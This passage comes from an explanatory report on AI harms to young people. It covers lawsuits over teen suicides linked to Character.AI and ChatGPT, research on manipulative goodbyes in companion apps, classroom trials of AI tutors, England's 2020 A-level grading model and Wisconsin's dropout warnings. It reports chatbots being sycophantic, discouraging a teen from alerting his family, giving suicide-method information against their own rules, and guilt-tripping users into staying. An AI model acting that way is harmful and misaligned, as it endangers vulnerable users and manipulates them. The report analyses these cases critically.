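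Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

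No court later made such a finding. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

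### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for homework, including geometry and chemistry. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. In a complaint that quotes his chat logs at length, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that by March 2025 he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after 2 a.m., and that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

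When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". It discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in, and it gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but no conversation ended as a result and nobody alerted his parents.

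The Raines say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". That is a better description of some of the alleged behaviour than of the rest.

| Alleged behaviour | Intended or failed safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering personal details | Intended | OpenAI advertised memory and turned it on by default |
| Warm language and offers to keep talking | Largely intended | OpenAI designed the default personality to be supportive |
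| Validating hopeless thoughts | Disputed | The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but training rewarded approval |
| Continuing to talk after he disclosed suicidal thoughts | Disputed | The rules called for crisis resources; the Raines say they also told ChatGPT to assume good intentions |
| Giving information about methods | Failed safeguard | The Model Spec told ChatGPT to refuse |
| Rating his last photograph, which showed preparations for suicide, as 0% risk | Malfunction | The detection was wrong |

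The most dangerous behaviour therefore fell short of OpenAI's own standards. But the features that worked as intended may have made this failure much more likely to cause harm, because they gave him reasons to spend hours a day telling ChatGPT things he told nobody else.

The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but this is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI was describing the April update, which reached users two weeks after Adam died. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the problem.

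OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. Both sides' figures could be right, because ChatGPT could have made those referrals in conversations that also included 377 flagged messages and long stretches in which it simply continued talking with him. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they don't rule out that it made him worse, and the safeguards mattered most for users with that history.

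In a filing republished by LexisNexis, OpenAI also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". That is hard to accept as a description of a teenager confiding in a chatbot. The Raines quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledging that teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The company has a better argument that the danger may have been less obvious when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In May 2025 it wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. But by the time Adam was sending dozens of flagged messages a month, the company had software that could detect the danger in his case.

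The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically, just as it already refused requests for copyrighted books. This would have cut off the information about methods, but it would also leave a suicidal teenager alone late at night and might teach him to disguise what he means. Bringing in a trained person would avoid both problems, but it requires staff and means telling someone what he said in confidence.

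No trial has decided between these accounts. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They are alleging a motive, but the training process described above could produce the same behaviour without one.

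### Goodbyes, loneliness and relief

Lawsuits concern the worst outcomes, so they are a poor guide to what happens to most users. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder with the same surname) and his colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot's reply could keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something to show them.

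The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment. This resembles the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds, which increases use without adding benefit. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, never used such replies, so companion chatbots can be built without them. The study doesn't show why the other five used them. Their makers may have intended it, or the models may have learned from fiction how lovers respond to being left. Sending a few extra messages is also much less serious than dependence.

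De Freitas and colleagues also found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, the relief recurred from day to day. These results are good evidence that companions comfort people in the short term, but they are not evidence against dependence, because a lonely person will return to something that reliably relieves loneliness.

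The largest trial of longer use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), had mixed results. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

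Lonely teenagers seem more attracted to chatbots that act like friends. Neugnot-Cerioli cites research in which a relational style appealed most to adolescents with worse family and peer relationships and more stress. They may also have the most to gain. For example, a boy with no adult he trusts can use a chatbot to practise telling his mother that he is being bullied, and if he then tells her, the chatbot has helped him. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in chatbots with a clear purpose than in ones that drift into companionship.

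A trial could test whether companion chatbots build dependence by giving teenagers either a warm, open-ended chatbot or an equally capable one that encourages them to talk to people they know, then measuring how often they see their friends after six months. Satisfaction ratings after one week would probably favour the warm, open-ended chatbot, even if its users later saw their friends less.

### What companies and legislators have changed

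Character.AI made the most drastic change. In November 2025, after briefly imposing a daily time limit, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them activities such as making stories and videos instead. This removes the hazardous conversations rather than filtering them, but only if the company can tell who is under 18. A teenager who loses a character there can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same part.

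OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. These controls address several features in the Raine complaint, but only for families who set them up. Many probably won't, since few of Meta's users hid like counts when they had to turn that option on themselves. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to those it judged to be under 18, whether or not a parent had set up controls.

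There is little public evidence on whether any of this helps. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced both measures. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. One case cannot show how often the safeguards fail, and it is unclear whether either measure applied to his account. OpenAI could learn much more by introducing a safeguard in some places before others and comparing how much time teenagers in each spend on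 ChatGPT late at night.

California passed SB 243, a law specific to companion chatbots, in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the child that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not talking to a human.

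These rules mostly concern what a chatbot says at particular moments. By the Raines' figures, Adam would have seen at most one break reminder on an average day in March, and none if he never talked for three hours without stopping. An early version of SB 243 addressed dependence more directly. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging increased use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. They also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using the products.

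## When learning tools raise scores and lower learning

Suppose an eleventh-grader has to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. She needs to work out the slope of the given line, remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, write an equation for the new line and simplify it. If she asks a chatbot, it can immediately give her the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. Her homework is correct, but she has practised none of the steps she will need in an exam.

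That equation would be enough for an engineer who needed it, but the pupil's teacher already knows the answer and set the problem so that she would do the work. Microsoft's research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), warns that analysis and reasoning can suffer if pupils use AI to bypass "the necessary struggle" of acquiring a skill. The pupil's mistakes are useful too, because if she writes that the slope is 2, her teacher can see what she has misunderstood, whereas a copied answer hides it.

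Learning is a lasting improvement in what a pupil can do without a tool, as distinct from assisted performance, which is what she can do with one. Homework marks are a reasonable proxy for learning when pupils do the work themselves. An assistant that gives quick, correct answers can raise those marks by doing the work for them, which makes the marks a worse proxy for learning.

### A trial in a Turkish high school

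The best-known experiment on this took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a leading scientific journal published in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems.

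The researchers divided the classes into three groups that differed only in what students could use during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and the last had a version of the chatbot that acted as a tutor. The table applies the estimated effects to the average scores of the group without AI.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
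|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had only books. Despite the large gain in practice, the tutor version made no clear difference to exam scores.

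The existence of the loss is more certain than its size. The estimate of 5.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10, and a simpler comparison that the researchers registered in advance puts the loss at 3.5 points.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints each chatbot's prompt. Both prompts told GPT-4 to help the pupil through the problem. The plain chatbot's prompt also told it to follow the pupil's instructions carefully, and pupils most often wanted the answer. The tutor's prompt included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It told GPT-4 to ask what the pupil had done so far, start with as little help as possible, and never give the full solution.

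Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor version therefore had the right answers and withheld them from pupils. The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mostly copying. If so, a more accurate chatbot would have raised practice scores without preventing the drop in exam scores.

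Most of the harm seems to have come from the plain chatbot giving answers on request, as it was designed to, rather than from its wrong answers, which were malfunctions. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than the others, and those who had used the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have had no reason to change either version.

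The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial did not measure what pupils remembered months later. Practice scores also counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy.

### Using AI for homework

At home, pupils can switch to a different chatbot. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county. By June 2025, about 80% of them said they used generative AI. After six months of use, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Among those who had used AI for about two years, scores fell by 24% in the high-school entrance exam and 18% in the college entrance exam.

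The study compares changes in users' scores with changes in non-users' scores, which accounts for fixed differences between the two groups. But it was not randomised, so it can't rule out that some pupils turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, which would have hurt their exam results anyway. Pupils also self-reported when they started using AI. The estimated loss is about 0.7 standard deviations of scores in one subject, compared with about 0.2 in the Turkish trial. Losses may build up as pupils fall behind, but such a large effect is also a reason to suspect that something else contributed.

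About 81% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, a pattern consistent with copying. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same in exams. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay that calls the study evidence of mass harm, points out that this is little comfort because so few users kept working for long. According to figures that Strömberg gave its author, only 20 pupils who had adopted AI ever averaged 75 minutes or more on homework, and each did so in only one month. The pupils who kept up their hours chose to do so and may be unusually conscientious. Their results suggest that AI does little harm to pupils who still do the work, but making the others spend longer on homework might not help them.

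*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change in Grade 5. Among people taking college placement tests, it fell only when nobody was supervising.

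The students' odds of getting a word problem right, again relative to graph problems, also fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If students had previously got 80% right, 25% lower odds would mean about 75%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a fall from about 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. This drop was measured in college students, so the ALEKS data show that children spent less time, but not that they learned less. The researchers could not see whether anyone was using AI, although it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only easily pasted problems and whose effect would disappear under supervision.

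### Trials in which AI helped

Some of the most encouraging results come from programmes with an adult in the room. In Edo State, Nigeria, the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that used GPT-4. According to ICTworks, teachers started each session with a suggested prompt, helped pupils as they worked and finished with a discussion. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. The more widely quoted gain of 0.31 is for a test that also covered AI and digital skills, which pupils would be expected to learn by using a chatbot for six weeks. The trial tested the whole programme, so the gains can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

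Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool from Stanford University, advises the tutor instead of the pupil, so the pupil cannot ask it for an answer. During an online chat, it suggests three replies, which the tutor can use, edit or replace. In a trial with 1,000 elementary pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if their tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports that the tool costs about $20 per tutor a year.

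Plain chatbots can help too, at least with older students. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI did better on an unaided test that day and a week later. Most used it to get explanations. The few who had it write for them handed in much better essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students without AI. Students chose how to use it, so this last comparison is not randomised. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

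*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a German experiment with 334 university students. The researchers expected students to learn more if they had to read for ten minutes before using an AI tutor. Instead, students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it, while those who had to wait showed no clear benefit. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant, but the result still counts against a simple rule that pupils should always try alone first.

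Different incentives may explain much of this. Fischer and colleagues paid students for their test results and gave them nothing to hand in, so the students had nothing to gain by copying, whereas pupils in the Turkish trial could raise their grades that way.

### Large school trials and what they measured

A tutor can look more or less effective depending on when researchers test the pupils. In spring 2025, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Human tutors checked every message before it went out. After a mistake, 93% of pupils who got help from the AI corrected their answer, compared with 65% of those who got a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, the gap was much smaller, with 66% of the AI group answering correctly compared with 56% of the hint group.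 The AI group also did 5.5 percentage points better than pupils with a human tutor alone, but the range of plausible differences included zero.

Eedi then planned a term-long trial with 1,200 pupils and an independent standardised test, registered as *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes what appear to be the results: Eedi's AI tutor matched human tutors while pupils were working but did not improve standardised test scores.

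The table compares results with and without the tool. Effects in standard deviations (SD) and percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | With the tool | Soon afterwards, without it | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice +48% | Exam −17% | Not measured |
| LearnLM Team, compared with written hints | Corrected answers +28 points | Next topic +10 points | Not measured |
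| Contractor and Reyes | Essay +0.34 SD | Test +0.28 SD | +0.21 SD after a week |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Homework +18% | Monthly exams −20% | Entrance exams −18% and −24% after about two years |

A company that reported only the first column could call all four successful. Only the Chinese study followed pupils for more than a few weeks, and it is the only one that did not assign them randomly.

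Another problem is that pupils may not use tutors that withhold answers. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, coaches pupils without giving answers. In a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, pupils consulted it on a third of the days they practised and after 17% of their mistakes, according to LA School Report. Their maths scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as from Khan Academy practice without the AI. Similarly, the most common reason Eedi's supervisors edited its AI's messages was that the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience.

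The Turkish tutor version may not be a complete solution, because it was tested in sessions where pupils could not open any other website. At home, a pupil who is tired of hints can paste the problem into a general-purpose chatbot, so a trial in a supervised classroom may overstate how much a well-designed tutor protects her.

A third large trial had a better result. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at 16, with ordinary revision. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the final test. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test never took the final one, and dropout was higher in the comparison group, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

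### Adaptive programs and streaks

Adaptive learning programs choose the next problem based on a pupil's earlier answers. Many are older than chatbots, and their record is fairly good. Strömberg and colleagues cite trials in India in which one such program greatly improved middle-school pupils' maths and Hindi. They also cite trials in rural China in which computer-assisted learning had strong effects only when schools followed the programme closely. Contractor and Reyes describe a newer trial in a high-school programming course that gave every pupil an AI tutor but adapted the order and difficulty of problems for only some. Smith (2026) reports a gain of 0.15 standard deviations on the final test for what appears to be the same study (*GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*).

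The usual difficulty is getting pupils to practise enough. Laurence Holt, an education writer quoted in *The 50 Percent Problem*, argued in 2024 that the benefits reported for online maths programs often apply only to the 5% of pupils who use them as intended. Makers of learning apps therefore have a good reason to add points, badges and streaks, which count the days in a row that a child has practised. Practising for a few minutes a day is a sensible way to learn vocabulary, for example.

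A streak or a points total measures activity rather than learning. Suppose a girl has 15 minutes, and an app gives her a point for each item she completes. Items she already knows take 20 seconds each, and items that would teach her something take three minutes. She can earn 45 points by repeating what she knows or 5 by learning something new. If the software also chooses items to maximise the number completed, it will pick the easy ones for her. The app's weekly report will then show her parents high accuracy and an unbroken streak, even though she has learned little.

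This example shows how the target could go wrong, but not that any particular app works this way. None of the trials above isolates the effect of a streak. A company could test one by switching it off for a random half of its users and giving both halves the same unaided test three months later. The company would have to test children who had stopped using the app too, because otherwise the comparison would leave out anyone the streak had put off. It could also change what the streak rewards, for example by requiring one correct answer each day to a question from the previous week.

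### When a tool helps and when it harms

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) concludes that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that without them it improves pupils' work and produces no real learning gains. The trials broadly support this. The best evidence on design comes from experiments that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards different ways of using the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering learners towards working with the AI, instead of having it do the work, raised their later scores. In one of the other two, written advice led learners to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

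A tool is most likely to help if the pupil still has to do whatever the exercise was supposed to teach. The girl with the parallel lines could safely ask software what "slope" means, or let it check her arithmetic if she can already do arithmetic. She will probably learn less if the same software works out the equation for her. Harm is most likely when she lacks the skill, can hand in the tool's answer for credit and is unsupervised.

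The OECD recommends that pupils learn first without generative AI, then with educational versions, and only then with general-purpose ones. That order is plausible, although Fischer and colleagues' result is a reason not to apply it too rigidly within a single lesson. However, their students were adults, and the benefits went mainly to those less prone to procrastination and distraction. Schoolchildren may need firmer limits, and in the Chinese study younger pupils lost more than older ones.

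There is little research on schoolchildren, but it is growing quickly. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers. An update from Stanford SCALE counted 52 by November 2026, including five new studies of pupils in American schools, and warned against generalising from them. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two studies by one researcher. A little practice with an AI tutor seemed to help struggling middle schoolers, while a different AI assistant lowered college students' grades. A school buying an AI tutor therefore needs results for that tutor from pupils of a similar age, tested without it.

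## How grading and warning systems can harm the pupils they sort

A pupil knows when she is using an AI tutor, but she may never see the software that schools and governments use to grade pupils, predict which of them will drop out, or search their messages for signs of danger. Given Raji and colleagues' doubts about such tools, it makes sense to start with what each tool's makers wanted and whether they got it.

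### England's A-level grades in 2020

A levels are exams that pupils in England take at about 18, and university places often depend on them. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. It still wanted pupils to have grades, and directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep national results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible.

Ofqual asked schools for the grade each pupil would probably have got in every subject, and for a ranking of the pupils. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why Ofqual relied on the rankings instead of simply issuing the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also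 likely to be more generous than others, which would have penalised pupils with strict teachers.

Its model was a set of formulas, not machine learning. For each subject at each school, it worked as follows.

1. It found what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade in recent years.
2. It adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams they take at 16.
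3. It went down the teachers' ranking and gave out grades in those proportions.
4. It moved some borderline pupils up or down to bring the subject's national results close to a prediction.

The adjustment in step 2 is

predicted share = c + r(q − p),

where c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached the grade or better. The terms p and q are the shares that national data would predict from the GCSE results of the earlier pupils and of this year's. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could match to them. In Ofqual's worked example, c is 42.7% for a grade B, p is 38.3%, q is 43.7% and r is 0.89, so the prediction is 47.5%. The school has 35 pupils, and the top 17 get a B or better. A few earlier pupils had failed, so the one ranked 35th fails too, unless step 4 rescues him.

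In an invented example, a school's past results would give a class of 20 pupils 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The class has the same GCSE results as earlier classes, and its teachers have predicted 5 As, 8 Bs, 6 Cs and 1 D.

| Rank in class | Teachers' grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | A |
| 3–5 | A | B |
| 6–8 | B | B |
| 9–13 | B | C |
| 14–16 | C | C |
| 17–19 | C | D |
| 20 | D | D |

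The pupils ranked third to fifth get Bs whatever the quality of their work, because the model doesn't use it. The third would get a B even if she were better than anyone the school has entered before. Her teachers can't help her by predicting more As, because the model doesn't use their predictions for a class this size. They could rank her second, but another pupil would then lose an A.

In small classes the teachers' grades did count. The past results of three pupils are a poor guide to how the next three will do, and Ofqual thought it indefensible to overrule a teacher on that basis. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year (n) and the number in the school's past data (m), which is 2/(1/n + 1/m). For example, a class of 10 with 30 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 15. Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight as this figure fell below 15, and left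 them unchanged in the smallest classes.

This was a reasonable response to weak data, but it let pupils in small classes benefit from their teachers' optimism. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes, the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points above in maths. Ofqual could have offset this nationally by marking larger classes down further, but chose not to. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Class sizes probably explain some of that gap, although Ofqual points out that changes also differ between types of school in normal years.

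### What the grading model achieved

The model worked by the government's measure. The national share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points on 2019, compared with the 12.5 points that the teachers' grades would have produced. The model did this by lowering 39.1% of the teachers' grades (about 281,000), while it left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Some 25,000 of the lowered grades fell by two grades or more.

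Not all of these count as injuries. Teachers had been optimistic, so many of these pupils would have got the lower grade in an exam. Some would have done better, but nobody can tell which. Ofqual acknowledged this, writing "We will never know" about pupils who thought they would have got a higher grade in an exam.

Ofqual had tested the method on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual considers its accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that the ranking of pupils was correct, and teachers working from memory and mock exams could not guarantee that. "Within one grade" is also a lenient standard, because a pupil who needs an A for her university place can lose it with a B. Giving every pupil in the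 country a B in 2019 would have met the standard for about 68% of grades.

Within a week of results day, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils instead received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. This reversed the lowered grades but brought back the problem the model was meant to solve, because pupils with strict teachers now competed against pupils with generous ones. Nearly all A-level pupils had turned 18 by then, but Ofqual had built the same kind of model for GCSEs, which pupils take at 16.

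The system worked as designed, but in ISO's terms its specification was insufficient. Although it covered the spread of grades across the country and fairness between schools, it gave an outstanding pupil at a school with a mediocre record no way to show what she could do.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A warning system only advises, so it should be safer than a model that decides something directly, as the A-level model did. From 2012, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to send schools a score for each pupil in the middle-school years. The score, from 0 to 100, estimated the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It was based on more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school, including attendance, suspensions, test scores, family income and race. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early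 Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a pupil counted as high-risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. About 11% of pupils got that label each year, and DPI advised schools to attend to them first.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the pupils rated low-risk did, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. In a randomly chosen pair of one graduate and one non-graduate, DEWS gave the graduate the better score about 80% of the time.

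Two Wisconsin pupils, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote in The Markup (2023), a news site that had investigated DEWS, that the system's predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure can only refer to the high-risk warnings, since almost everyone with a low-risk label graduated. It roughly agrees with Perdomo and colleagues, who found that about 70 of every 100 pupils with a red, high-risk label graduated on time. About 30 did not, compared with 3 of every 100 low-risk pupils, so the label did identify pupils at much greater risk, but it didn't mean that any one of them would probably drop out. A teacher could easily have thought it did, and The Markup reported that the educators who used DEWS had received little training in how it produced its predictions.

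The Markup found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about White ones, but Perdomo and colleagues found that its scores were closer to the truth for non-White pupils. They also found that, among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached those White pupils sooner.

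Both can be true, because they measure different things. Suppose a red label means the same for two groups, so that 70% of pupils with one graduate and 97% of pupils without one do. In the first group, 10% of pupils get the label. In the second, where more pupils are poor and change schools often, 40% do. Of the pupils who go on to graduate, 7% in the first group and 32% in the second will have had a red label. The second group therefore gets far more false alarms, even though the label means the same for both. DPI could not have resolved one complaint without making the other worse. Correcting the Wisconsin scores so that pupils at equal risk had equal priority for help would have widened this gap, because it would have meant fewer red labels for White pupils or more for the others.

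### Why an accurate warning may not help

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the label helped pupils. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off are almost identical, so if those labelled high risk graduate more often, the label is probably the reason. They estimated that moving from moderate to high risk raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Because the interval is so wide, the label may have helped a good deal or not at all, although The Markup, which had seen an early version of the study, reported that DEWS had no effect.

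The same interval is mildly reassuring about stigma. If the label had badly discouraged pupils near the cut-off, their graduation rate should have fallen, and a fall of more than two points looks unlikely. The comparison can't detect harm to pupils with much lower scores, or harm that doesn't keep a pupil from graduating.

A risk score can identify pupils who may leave school, but it doesn't show what would persuade them to stay. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), DPI gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response. A counsellor with a list of pupils flagged red but no tutors to offer can do little with it.

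Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They built a second model that used only data about schools and districts, and used each model to select the 11% of pupils at greatest risk. Of the pupils selected with individual data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those selected without it. If some form of help raised every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils from either group would produce 50 more graduates. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and they can be found without an algorithm. The simpler method would overlook struggling pupils at good schools. It also works in Wisconsin partly because the state is so segregated, so Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming it would work in New York.

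Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools in which a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in the same trial. A year is too short to find out whether more of those pupils graduated.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk prediction should be a "self-negating" prophecy. In a hypothetical group of 100 pupils labelled high-risk, 70 would have graduated without the label. If the label brings help and 75 graduate, only 25 of the warnings come true. If teachers give up on them and only 65 graduate, 35 come true. An official who judged the system by its accuracy would rate it higher in the second case, where the label reduced the number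 of pupils who graduated.

### What a label does to a pupil

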